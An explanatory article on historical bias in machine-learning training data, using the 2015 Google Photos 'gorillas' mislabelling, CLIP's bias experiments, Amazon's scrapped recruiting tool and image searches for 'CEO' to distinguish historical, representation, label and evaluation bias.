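# Historical bias in training data: why it is hard to detect and what the Google Photos mislabelling shows

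## How image labellers learn from examples

Machine-learning systems learn rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. The examples are photographs, descriptions and other records that people have made of the world, and they contain omissions and prejudices as well as facts. Researchers call an unwanted pattern of this sort historical bias when it would appear even in perfectly sampled and measured data. In one of the most widely discussed errors by a machine-learning system, Google Photos, an app that stores people's pictures and sorts them by what they show, filed photos of Black people under "gorillas" in 2015. Google said it was "appalled" and apologised, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

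*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines the task of an image labeller, or tagger, as applying tags that describe the salient aspects of a picture. It distinguishes this from object recognition, which aims to list everything in view and whose output often goes to another machine, such as a car that has to avoid an obstacle. Tags mostly go to people, who use them to search an album or, if they are blind, to learn what a picture shows, so a tagger's mistakes tend to reach them directly.

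### Collecting pictures and attaching labels

An image labeller learns from a training set, a collection of pictures each paired with a label such as "dog" or "beach". A trained model that assigns categories to new pictures is a classifier, and the categories it assigns are also called labels.

*Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes an early version of Google's image labeller, used in the photo search that the company launched that year. The incident happened two years later and may have involved a different model. The team began with about 2,000 categories, taken from the most popular labels on Google's own photo service and limited to things a person could recognise by eye. It used 5,000 training images per category and launched with only the 1,100 categories on which the system was most precise. Each category was a numbered entity rather than a word, so that "jaguar" the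 animal and "Jaguar" the carmaker stayed separate.

The training images came from the web, where a picture of a flower is often a careful close-up. A personal snapshot may also include a garden fence and many other things. The team knew about this difference, and Rosenberg reports that the system coped well with it. People chose the categories, cut them from 2,000 to 1,100, and decided where to get the pictures. Gaps, old stereotypes or wrong answers can enter at any of these points.

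### Reducing the average error

The model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. It takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each category. Before training, the scores are close to random. Training compares the scores with the picture's label, computes a penalty for the mismatch, called the loss, and shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this with the next batch of pictures, many thousands of times.

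A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score on the correct label. If the right answer gets 0.99, the loss is 0.01; at 0.55 it is 0.60, and at 0.05 it is 3.0. What training tries to make small is the average of these penalties:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, $\ell$ the loss on one picture, and $n$ the number of pictures. Now suppose the pictures show people from several groups, and group $k$ supplies $n_k$ of them. Sorting the same sum by group gives

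$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, L_k(\theta)$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss within group $k$. A group with 5% of the pictures enters with a weight of 0.05. Halving its loss from 1.0 to 0.5, a large improvement for the people in it, lowers the total by 0.025. Trimming everyone else's loss from 0.20 to 0.17 lowers the total by 0.0285, which is more.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call the result representation disparity, meaning a low average loss but a high loss for some small group. In their toy problem, a model has to pick a single number for everybody. The right number is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and the loss is the squared distance from the right number. When the groups are the same size, the best choice is 0 and everybody's loss is 1. When 95% of people are in the −1 group, the best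 choice is −0.9. The larger group's loss falls to 0.01, the smaller group's rises to 3.61, and the average drops to 0.19. If the loss is plain distance instead of squared distance, the best choice is −1, and the smaller group has no effect on it.

A photo labeller is much more flexible than a single number. With enough capacity, it can fit both groups' training pictures, which largely removes the trade-off for those pictures. The smaller group still has a second disadvantage, because the model has fewer relevant examples to draw on when it labels a new picture. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that even if the training set mirrors the population exactly, the model will probably be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population. This isn't certain, because a small group can benefit from everyone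 else's examples if its pictures resemble theirs in the ways that matter for the task.

### Turning scores into a label

Suppose a classifier scores a photo 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "horse", two animals that Google Photos confused in May 2015, according to a report cited by the BBC. Someone has to choose a rule for turning these scores into what the app displays. The rule usually includes a threshold, the lowest score at which a label appears. Many classifiers also make the scores for all the categories on their list add up to 1, so changing the list changes the scores.

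| Categories and scores | Rule | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| dog 0.55, horse 0.45 | show the highest score | "dog" |
| dog 0.55, horse 0.45 | show anything above 0.6 | no label |
| dog 0.55, horse 0.45 | show anything above 0.4 | "dog" and "horse" |
| horse 1.00 ("dog" taken off the list) | show anything above 0.6 | "horse" |
| dog 0.35, donkey 0.35, horse 0.29 ("donkey" added, matching as well as "dog") | show anything above 0.5 | no label |

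The photo and how well it matches each word are the same in every row. In the fourth row, only one category is left, so it gets the whole score however poorly it fits, and a threshold can't filter it out.

Some classifiers score each category separately, in which case adding "donkey" would leave "dog" at 0.55. Even these classifiers can never produce a label that is missing from their list of categories. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong labels, but a search for "dog" then misses more dogs. A score of 0.55 can be read as a 55% chance of being right only if someone has checked that about 55% of labels with that score are correct.

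### Checking the result

Developers keep some examples, called the held-out test set, out of training so they can measure how well the model does on new cases. Suresh and Guttag describe the usual routine, in which developers also set aside a validation set for comparing versions of the model and don't use the test set until the end. If they tune the model against the test pictures, the final score no longer measures performance on unfamiliar ones.

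Rosenberg reports that Google's 2013 system had double the average precision of the other approaches the team had tried, measured on Google's own test set. Precision is the share of the labels a system applies that are correct. This was a real advance, but a single figure doesn't show how results differ by who is in the pictures. If 5% of the photos in a test set show one group, a classifier that is right on half of those and on 98% of the rest still scores 95.6% overall.

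### Models that learn from captions

The 2013 system was a fixed-category classifier, so its developers chose the list of categories before training. To add a category, they had to collect labelled pictures of it and train the system again. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which instead learns from pictures and the text that accompanies them online. The team searched public internet sources for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and took up to 20,000 picture-and-text pairs for each, collecting 400 million pairs in total. Nobody labelled the pictures specifically for training, because the text people had already written beside them served as the labels.

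CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. It trains on batches of 32,768 pairs of pictures and texts. Each batch has just over a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. Training adjusts the networks so that the lists of numbers become more alike for real pairs and less alike for false ones.

To use the trained model as a classifier, a developer types in the categories, usually as phrases like "a photo of a dog". *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) gives the score for category $c$ as

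$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(v(x), t(c))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(\cos(v(x), t(c'))/\tau\right)}$$

where $v(x)$ stands for the picture's numbers, $t(c)$ for the phrase's numbers, $\cos$ for their similarity, and $\tau$ for a constant, fixed in training, that controls how sharply the scores separate. The sum underneath runs over every category the developer typed in, which is why the scores depend on the list.

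*Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) recounts that CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. This matched an established fixed-category model trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million examples, none of which CLIP used. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while developing the model, so the tests were not fully independent of its development. They also describe the image-text pairs from the web as unfiltered and uncurated, and write that CLIP models learn many social biases from them.

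Two of their experiments repeat the dog-and-horse exercise on real photographs. In one, CLIP had to sort 10,000 face photos using a list of race and gender categories, to which the team had added crime-related words such as "thief" and non-human ones such as "animal". CLIP put 35.0% of the photos of children aged 3 to 9 in a crime-related or non-human category. When the team added the word "child" to the list, the figure fell to 4.3%. For people in their twenties, it fell only slightly, from 16.3% to 15.0%. The model and its training data were the same in both runs, so the change to the list caused the drop. The bad associations may still have been there, because "child" was a better match and outscored the crime-related and non-human words.

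The other experiment used photos of members of the US Congress and varied the threshold. At 4%, the top labels for men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Someone using only the 4% threshold would have had no sign of the labels that appeared at 0.5%.

Later models have mostly kept CLIP's design. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) lists several, including OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, that changed the data or the loss but kept the pair of networks. Google Photos has moved in a similar direction. Google Research (2024) described a search for the app that matches photos to descriptions in ordinary language. According to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, a simple search such as "dog" usually needs only a first page of results, while Gemini models handle harder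 requests. An explanation of the 2015 error that relies on a fixed list of categories therefore may not apply to the current app.

### Two senses of "bias" and two kinds of harm

In statistics, bias means a systematic departure from the true value and implies no blame, while in everyday speech it means prejudice or unfair treatment. Google's machine-learning glossary lists both senses and distinguishes them from the "bias term", a constant inside a model.

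Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, treat statistical and moral bias as deviations from a standard, and insist that anyone who alleges bias should name the standard. Their example is a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may show no statistical bias relative to that city's traffic but is biased relative to traffic across the United States. Statistical and moral standards can also conflict. If past healthcare decisions were unjust, a developer might deliberately train on data that departs from the record, accepting statistical bias to avoid moral bias. A photo labeller could likewise reproduce the web's captions exactly and still treat people unfairly.

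In 2017, Solon Barocas and colleagues distinguished two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when people unfairly lose out on a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job. Representational harm occurs when a system's output lowers the standing of a group, for instance by demeaning it. Suresh and Guttag illustrate both with a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when someone looks up African American names. The advertisements cause representational harm by repeating a stereotype, even if no lender sees them. If a lender does see them and turns an applicant down as a result, that is also allocational harm.

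The "gorillas" label is a representational harm. Katzman and colleagues observe that neither the word nor the photo would have been a problem alone. Together they are demeaning because Black people have long been likened to gorillas to dehumanise them, and the label harms all Black people, not only those in the photo.

An ordinary loss function does not account for the history that makes some wrong labels more offensive than others. The logarithmic loss, for example, depends only on the score for the correct label. If a photo of a person scores 0.05 for "person", the penalty is 3.0, whether the rest of the score went to "statue" or to "gorilla".

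## The Google Photos mislabelling and what Google did about it

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. On Sunday 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old Black web developer in Brooklyn, saw that the app had filed pictures of a Black friend under "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter and wrote, "My friend's not a gorilla." The other groups in the screenshot, including airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes, cars and a graduation, appeared to be labelled correctly, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* (2015).

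Sources give different dates. Copies of Alciné's tweets in news stories are dated 29 June, probably because of a time-zone difference. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, gives 3 June in one field of its entry *Images of Black People Labeled as Gorillas* and 29 June in another. The 3 June date doesn't match any account that names a day.

### How Alciné came upon the photos

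Alciné gave his own account three months later to the New York radio station WNYC, in *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). While scrolling through his photos, he noticed that Google had started to categorise them. The app had recognised his brother's graduation, but it had labelled a series of photos of him and a friend at a concert "gorilla". He told WNYC that, of all the derogatory terms the app might have used, "that one came up".

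The New York Times reporter Cade Metz (2021) gives a different account in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?*, in which a friend sent Alciné a link to snapshots that the friend had posted to Google Photos. Alciné clicked on it, noticed a folder called "gorillas" and found that it contained more than 80 photos he had taken of a friend nearly a year earlier, at a concert in Prospect Park.

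The two accounts disagree about whether Alciné was looking through his own library or following a link, and about whether he was in the pictures himself. Most news stories from 2015 said he was in them. CBS News described "a set of selfies", while the AFP story in The Express Tribune, *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'* (2015), mentioned a single picture of a Black couple. In a second tweet, which supports the selfie version, Alciné wrote that the app was doing this only with "photos I have with her" and that he had cut the results short because they were personal.

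The screenshot showed only some of the photos, so a reporter working from it couldn't have counted them all. The figure of more than 80 therefore doesn't contradict the early stories, but it rests on one article published almost six years after the event. Metz writes that Alciné might have let one wrong tag go, but not 80. If the figure is right, the app repeated its mistake many times, but on pictures of the same friend at the same concert.

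### Google's reply and the removal of the label

Yonatan Zunger, chief architect of Google's social products, answered Alciné on Twitter. CBS News reports that he replied about two hours after the first tweet, while a New York Times blog post of 1 July, reproduced in Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015), says he replied within an hour and a half. Alciné told the newspaper that he had expected posting publicly to get the problem fixed faster than waiting for a response.

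Zunger called the error "100% Not OK" and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account to find out how it happened. A couple of hours later he said a fix was on its way. The label appeared in both the app's automatic groups and its search results, and the engineers didn't remove it from both at once. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* includes tweets in which Alciné reported that two photos still came up under "Gorilla" and "Gorillas". Zunger passed this on, then wrote that the app should no longer be making "piles" with that label. The Guardian Nigeria reported that on Monday he said Google still had search results to clear up. WNYC reported that the company resolved the problem within 14 hours.

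"Resolved" here means that Google had removed the word. The New York Times post described Google as temporarily removing nearly everything to do with gorillas, including the label and the ability to search for it. Google could do this overnight because it didn't have to make the classifier any better at recognising people. The reports don't make clear whether the engineers took the category out of the classifier or left it there and hid the word from users. Either way, the app could no longer show the label on photos of Black people or of gorillas.

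Google sent its apology to the news agency AFP late on Wednesday 1 July. The company said that it was appalled, promised immediate action and conceded that there was "still clearly a lot of work to do with automatic image labeling". Alciné wasn't fully satisfied, and told the BBC that he wanted to know "what kind of images and people" Google had used in the system's initial training. He also said that only time would tell whether the company's talk of recruiting more people of colour would produce results.

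### Explanations from Google and its former staff

Zunger offered some technical reasons in his tweets. He wrote that image recognition can go wrong when something obscures a face, and NDTV quoted him as also mentioning the "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting". Contrast matters because a classifier works only from pixel values. If a camera sets its exposure for a bright stage or sky, a dark face in the same picture may vary so little in brightness that the eyes, nose and mouth are hard to make out. Software can increase the contrast to bring them out, but a setting that suits one skin tone or light may not suit another.

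According to Android Authority, he added that the app had previously labelled people of all races as dogs. If so, Google already knew that the app could label people as animals.

PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* also quotes Zunger on two longer-term fixes. One was better recognition of dark-skinned faces, and the other was linguistic, concerning "words to be careful about in photos of people". A company could make the second fix without making progress on the first, for instance by requiring a much higher confidence score before the app shows an animal's name on a picture that may contain a person.

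The explanation now repeated most often came eight years later, from two unnamed former Google employees who had worked on the technology. They told The New York Times, for *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas* (2023), that Google had not included enough photos of Black people in its training images, so the system confused darker-skinned people with gorillas. They also said the company had missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before release. The article gives no figures for either shortage.

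PetaPixel's summary of that article attributes the point about training data to Google itself, which is a mistake, or at least goes further than the original. Michael Marconi, a Google spokesman, told the newspaper that working with experts and using more varied collections of images had improved the company's technology. His statement implies that the earlier datasets were less diverse, but he did not say that this caused the 2015 error.

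Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in the kind of machine learning that Google used, told WNYC that people would have to tell the machine why particular mistakes are wrong, and that this would take "thousands or millions" of examples, not two or three. He thought that companies using such systems had to accept that there would be mistakes and deal with them. At about the same time, the photo site Flickr was also receiving complaints that it had tagged people as "animals" and concentration camps as "jungle gyms".

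These explanations are compatible. A poorly exposed face is harder to recognise for a system that has seen few like it, and more testers might have caught the result whatever its cause. Alciné was inclined to blame the data. He told Metz that machine learning is like lasagna, because getting the ingredients wrong early on ruins the whole dish.

### Searching for gorillas in 2018 and 2023

The temporary removal was still in place in January 2018, when the magazine Wired published *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*. Wired had tested the app on a collection of animal photos. MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) summarized the finding that the app could identify other creatures, but Google had censored the tags for many primates. The Guardian's story on the test listed "chimpanzee" and "monkey" among the blocked words, so the block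 covered more than the one word in Alciné's screenshot. Wired also found that Google Lens, a tool that searches the web from a photo, could not identify a gorilla.

Apple Photos had the same gap by 2019. In *Suggested searches in Apple Photos* (2019), an iPhone user describes searching for "gorilla" and getting no results, despite having photos of gorillas. Another user complained on Apple's support forum that year that the software "can't find monkeys in photos on my device".

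In May 2023 New York Times reporters ran a broader comparison, using four companies' products to search a collection they had assembled of 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects.

| Service | Searches for other animals | Search for gorillas |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | found most of them, including cats and kangaroos | nothing |
| Apple Photos | found particular animals accurately | only pictures with the written word in them, such as one of Gorilla Tape |
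| Microsoft OneDrive | nothing for any animal tried | nothing |
| Amazon Photos | results for every search, with wrong animals mixed in | a mixture of primates |

Google Photos also returned nothing for baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection had pictures of them all. Apple Photos also failed to find most primates. The exception in both apps was the lemur, which is less closely related to humans than apes are.

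Google's and Apple's apps did well on other animals but failed on nearly all the primates, which suggests a deliberate block. Empty results alone don't prove one, since Microsoft's service found no animals at all, probably because it was bad at the task. Marconi confirmed that Google had stopped its app from labelling anything as a monkey or an ape. His wording closely fits the test, because baboons are monkeys, and gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans are apes, while lemurs are neither. Apple declined to comment, so a block in its app remains a well-supported guess.

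The reporters also showed Google Lens a dog, and it suggested a breed, but it did not name a gorilla, chimpanzee, baboon or orangutan. For these it offered only "visual matches", pictures that it rated as similar, and the matches for the gorilla were pictures of other gorillas. This is the best public sign that at least one of Google's systems could recognise a gorilla while the company withheld the word. But matching one clear picture of a gorilla to others doesn't show how often the system would have confused a person with one.

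### Arguments over keeping the block

Google said it removed the labels because their benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, worked with the Photos team and supported the removal. She told The New York Times that one had to weigh how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of perpetuating a stereotype. She added that because billions of people use Google's services, even a glitch that affects one user in a billion will come to light, and a single mistake can have "massive social ramifications".

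Her argument depends on how often the app makes the error and how much harm each error does compared with a failed search. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an app holds a trillion photos and wrongly puts "gorilla" on a person in one of every billion. Even that extremely low error rate produces 1,000 such labels. Suppose also that the block spoils 10 million searches by people who want their zoo pictures. Blocking the word is then the better choice if each wrong label does more than 10,000 times as much harm as a failed search. Many people would accept that, given what the word has meant. But if better recognition cut the wrong labels from 1,000 to one, that label would have to do more than 10 million times as much harm as a failed search. Mitchell supported removing the label "at least for a while", and the block had already lasted almost eight years when she said so.

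Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, was less comfortable with it. He speculated that Google and Apple might by then be able to tell primates from humans but did not want to risk their reputations on another mistake. He still thought the problem was important to solve, and asked, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" Computer vision is also used to steer cars and find suspects, where developers can't deal with a misidentification by removing a label.

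Mitchell and Ordóñez could both be right, since she was defending a decision about what to show users and he was asking how well the software recognises people. But the block makes his question harder to answer. As long as the app never displays the label, nobody outside Google can count how often it would have been wrong, and users cannot judge the company's improvements. Alciné was dismayed that the problem remained and told the newspaper that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

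### The Nest camera

Some years after 2015, Google's Nest home-security camera made a similar error during internal testing, mistaking some Black people for animals. The camera used AI to decide whether a person on the property was familiar or a stranger. Google rushed to fix the fault before the product reached users. This account comes from one unnamed person who worked at Google at the time and spoke to The New York Times. The newspaper's report does not include the date, the number of errors or a description of the fix.

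If the account is accurate, it lends some support to the former employees' complaint about testing, because in this case testers found the mistake before customers could. It also means that blocking words in Google Photos had not fixed the underlying problem in the company's other products. It is unknown whether the camera and the photo app shared a model or any training images. Testing did not catch every error. In 2021, a Nest customer got alerts that his mother was at the door when it was his mother-in-law.

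### Photo search since 2023

Google has since rebuilt the search function. In September 2024 it introduced search by description and the Gemini-based Ask Photos, which was at first available only to some users in the United States, according to Aspinall's *Improved search in Google Photos* (2024). In June 2025 Google added the older "classic" search to Ask Photos to speed up simple requests. In March 2026, after more complaints, it announced a switch that turns Ask Photos off, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026).

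Any of these changes could have ended the block on primates or left it in place. No published test from 2024, 2025 or 2026 has come to light, so the latest known is the New York Times comparison of May 2023. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated web page, says that the app still refuses to label gorillas "nearly a decade later", but it doesn't describe a new test.

Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A block would explain this, but so would ordinary unreliability, since the same users are unhappy with other simple searches. *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (Android Authority, 2026) describes a user whose searches of his own photos for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana" failed in both Ask Photos and classic search, while "hemp"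 brought up the pictures. That looks very much like a filter on particular words, which makes it plausible that Google still uses such filters in photo search, though it doesn't show that "gorilla" is among the filtered words.

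## Historical bias, under-representation and wrong labels

The two former Google employees blamed the 2015 error on a shortage of photos of Black people in the training set, and Alciné also suspected the data. A training set can be at fault in several ways, and a fix for one may not help with another. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, distinguish seven sources of harm in a machine-learning system. Four of these, all kinds of bias, matter most for a photo labeller.

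### The four definitions

Historical bias exists when a model would cause harm even if its developer sampled and measured perfectly, because of how the world is or was. Suresh and Guttag give the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from large amounts of text to represent the meanings of words. Embeddings link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, and a chatbot or translation program built on them can repeat these stereotypes.

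Representation bias occurs only when a sample under-represents part of the population and the model therefore works badly for some of the people it is used on. Developers can cause this under-representation by sampling from the wrong place or time, for instance by building a model on data from Boston and using it in Indianapolis, or in Boston 30 years later. They can also sample unevenly, as when the only records of an infection come from patients ill enough for doctors to order further tests.

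Label bias means that recorded labels are wrong in a way that differs between groups. Suresh and Guttag include it in a broader category, measurement bias, which also covers faults in a model's inputs. Many labels are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the one that matters, as health spending does for health need. Suppose a company counts errors to judge the quality of its workers, but watches one factory more closely than the others. That factory will record more errors even if its work is just as good, and the company may then watch it more closely still. Random mistakes are less serious because, as Suresh and Guttag wrote in their 2019 preprint, a model trained on enough data should turn out about the same as if the measurements had been correct.

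Evaluation bias occurs when the test set or the metric doesn't reflect the people the model will be used on. Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% of IJB-A, two face datasets that researchers use to compare systems. A system that failed on all of these women would lose at most 7.4 percentage points of accuracy on Adience. Developers pick models by their test scores, so evaluation bias can lead them to keep a bad model, though it doesn't itself make the model worse.

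### The sampling and measurement functions

Suresh and Guttag also describe the making of a dataset as a series of functions. Let $X$ stand for the features a developer would ideally like to have and $Y$ for the true labels. In simplified form, the steps are

$$(X_N, Y_N)\ \xrightarrow{\ s\ }\ (X_n, Y_n)\ \xrightarrow{\ r,\ t\ }\ (X'_n, Y'_n)\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{training}\ }\ f_{\text{actual}}$$

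The sampling function $s$ picks $n$ people from a population of $N$. The measurement functions $r$ and $t$ then turn the ideal features $X$ and labels $Y$ into the recorded versions $X'$ and $Y'$. In hiring, $r$ reduces a candidate to a resume and $t$ reduces the candidate's ability to a rating. The developer wants a model that predicts $Y$ from $X$, but training can only produce one that predicts $Y'$ from $X'$. Another function, $k$, computes the test score, often on data that was sampled and measured separately.

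| Bias | Where the fault lies | Effect of adding training examples from the affected group |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | $s$, or the population it draws on | the model usually improves for that group |
| Label | $t$ | the model learns the wrong labels more precisely |
| Historical | the population itself | none, if the new examples follow the same pattern |
| Evaluation | $k$, or the test data | none on the test, which stays as blind as before |

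The preprint placed historical bias in $r$ and $t$, along with measurement bias. The 2021 version places it in the distribution of $X$ and $Y$ across the whole population. This fits the definition better, since historical bias is supposed to remain even when measurement is perfect.

The third row also has an exception, because a developer can design $s$ to over-sample or under-sample on purpose. The training set then no longer has the proportions of the world it came from, which Suresh and Guttag think may counter historical bias. Collecting more of the same data won't have this effect, because it leaves the proportions unchanged.

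### The smile detector and the hiring model

The preprint opens with two invented cases. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She adds pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector gets better at recognising women's smiles. A colleague has a model trained on people's ratings of job candidates, and it seldom predicts that a woman is suitable. He also adds many more women to his data, but the model behaves as before.

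Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are suitable, but the raters wrongly reject 40% of the suitable women. The records then show 50% of men and only 30% of women as suitable. If the model estimates the women's rate from $n$ of them, it gets roughly

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.4)\ \pm\ \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{n}}$$

With 100 women, the typical sampling error is 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 it is under half a point, but the model is still estimating the wrong number, because adding women shrinks the term with $n$ in it and does not change the 0.4. To change that, the colleague would need better raters or a different label, such as job performance after hiring, though managers' prejudices could affect that too. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) simulates label bias in much the same way, by turning one group's positive labels negative with a fixed probability.

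The smile detector has no such problem because anyone can check its labels by looking at the pictures. The contrast is weaker in the 2021 version, where Suresh and Guttag replaced it with a model that detects heart attacks from hospital records. Those labels depend on doctors recognising the heart attack, and Suresh and Guttag warn that diagnoses are less accurate for some groups. If the doctors missed heart attacks in women, more records from the same hospital would contain the same omissions. So a developer who sees a model failing on women needs to know how the labels were produced before she can choose a fix.

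### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon abandoned a hiring model similar to the colleague's. Dastin's (2018) Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, is based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. The company began building programs in 2014 to give job candidates one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes.

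By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and resumes that contained the word "women's", for example in the name of a chess club. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' resumes. Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that the programs wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

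Dastin's explanation is that the models learned from ten years of resumes, most of which came from men, but this imbalance alone can't explain why they penalised the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each. The word would then have no connection with being hired, and a model trained to predict hiring would not learn to penalise it, except from chance patterns among so few women. The penalty could have come from label bias, if past recruiters had favoured men. It could also have arisen if the models scored how closely a new resume resembled the old ones, because a word that was rare in the old ones would then count against a candidate. In that case, more resumes from women might have helped.

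Dastin does not report what the models were trained to predict, so the case supports the general worry about learning from past hiring but doesn't show which fault was responsible. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random when Amazon shut the project down. Nobody has shown that a woman lost a job because of the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

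### Image searches for "CEO"

The definitions are harder to apply when people disagree about the right output, such as whether an image search for "CEO" should show the true share of women. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, compared the top 100 Google image results for each of a range of jobs, collected in July 2013, with US labour statistics. The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a news release about the study, reports that women were 11% of the people in the "CEO" results but 27% of American CEOs. Most gaps were smaller. Across the 45 occupations in the final comparison, a job with 50% women would have had about 45% women in its pictures.

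The true share of women depends on who counts as a CEO. The 27% comes from national statistics on the whole occupation. In the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, women held 5% of the top jobs in 2018, according to a figure Suresh and Guttag cite. *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that women ran 11% of the Fortune 500 by 2026, but only 6.8% of the Global 500, the largest companies in the world. The share of women in Google's 2013 results was the same as their share of Fortune 500 CEOs in 2026.

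Even if people agreed on the share of women in a job, a search engine might have reason to show a different share. Kay and colleagues found that altered search results shifted people's estimates of how many women do a job by about 7% on average. This finding can support showing the true share, since a page with equal numbers of men and women would give viewers a false idea of the present. It can also support departing from the true share, which would keep showing viewers that mostly men do the job. The researchers took no position on whether designers should correct the results. Suresh and Guttag would leave the decision to a range of people, including those the results affect.

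The best answer probably depends on why someone is searching. The true share matters to a person who wants to know how many CEOs are women, but not to one who needs a picture for a slide. A page with 11% women in a country where the share is 27% is useful to neither. User satisfaction is a poor guide because Kay and colleagues also found that people rated results more highly when they matched the stereotype of the job.

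Google later changed its results to show more women. Yunhe Feng, Chirag Shah and others at the University of Washington tested searches for ten occupations in a study presented in 2022. The share of women in the results for "CEO" matched current statistics, but adding "United States" to the search brought back fewer women. This supports Shah's suspicion that the problem "had only been fixed on the surface".

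### Small groups in a perfect sample

Even when a sample includes each group in the right proportion, estimates for a small group can be much less accurate. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 people, and a developer uses it to estimate the rate of a complication that affects 20% of both pregnant and non-pregnant people. The typical error is about 1.3 percentage points for the 950 people who are not pregnant and 5.7 points for the 50 who are.

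To get the same precision for both groups, the developer needs 950 pregnant people. The developer can either sample 19,000 people in the true proportions or deliberately oversample pregnant people. Oversampling is much cheaper, but a statistician would call the resulting sample unrepresentative. "Representative" can therefore mean that a sample matches the population or that it contains enough people from every group, and these two meanings can conflict. Representation bias concerns whether there are enough people from every group.

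### Accurate records of an unjust world

It can seem odd to call a dataset historically biased when it is accurate. If women hold 27% of the top jobs, a dataset with the same proportion is correct, and one could object that the injustice is in the world rather than in the data.

"Bias" here describes how well the record suits a purpose. In their preprint, Suresh and Guttag define historical bias as a mismatch between the world as it is and the values or objectives that a model should carry forward, and call it a "normative concern". For example, a word embedding trained on text from a particular decade reflects that decade's prejudices, according to research by Garg and colleagues cited in the 2021 version of the paper. A historian studying those prejudices would want them left in, but a company that used the same embedding to sort job applications would be using a biased model.

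*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) says that historical bias exists when something relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as gender, but in principle should not. Its example is the difference in average income between men and women, where this results from long-lasting social barriers. The definition explicitly includes a moral judgement about whether a difference should exist, and people who make different assumptions about equality between groups will judge differently.

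This reply succeeds, I think it fair to say, at a price.

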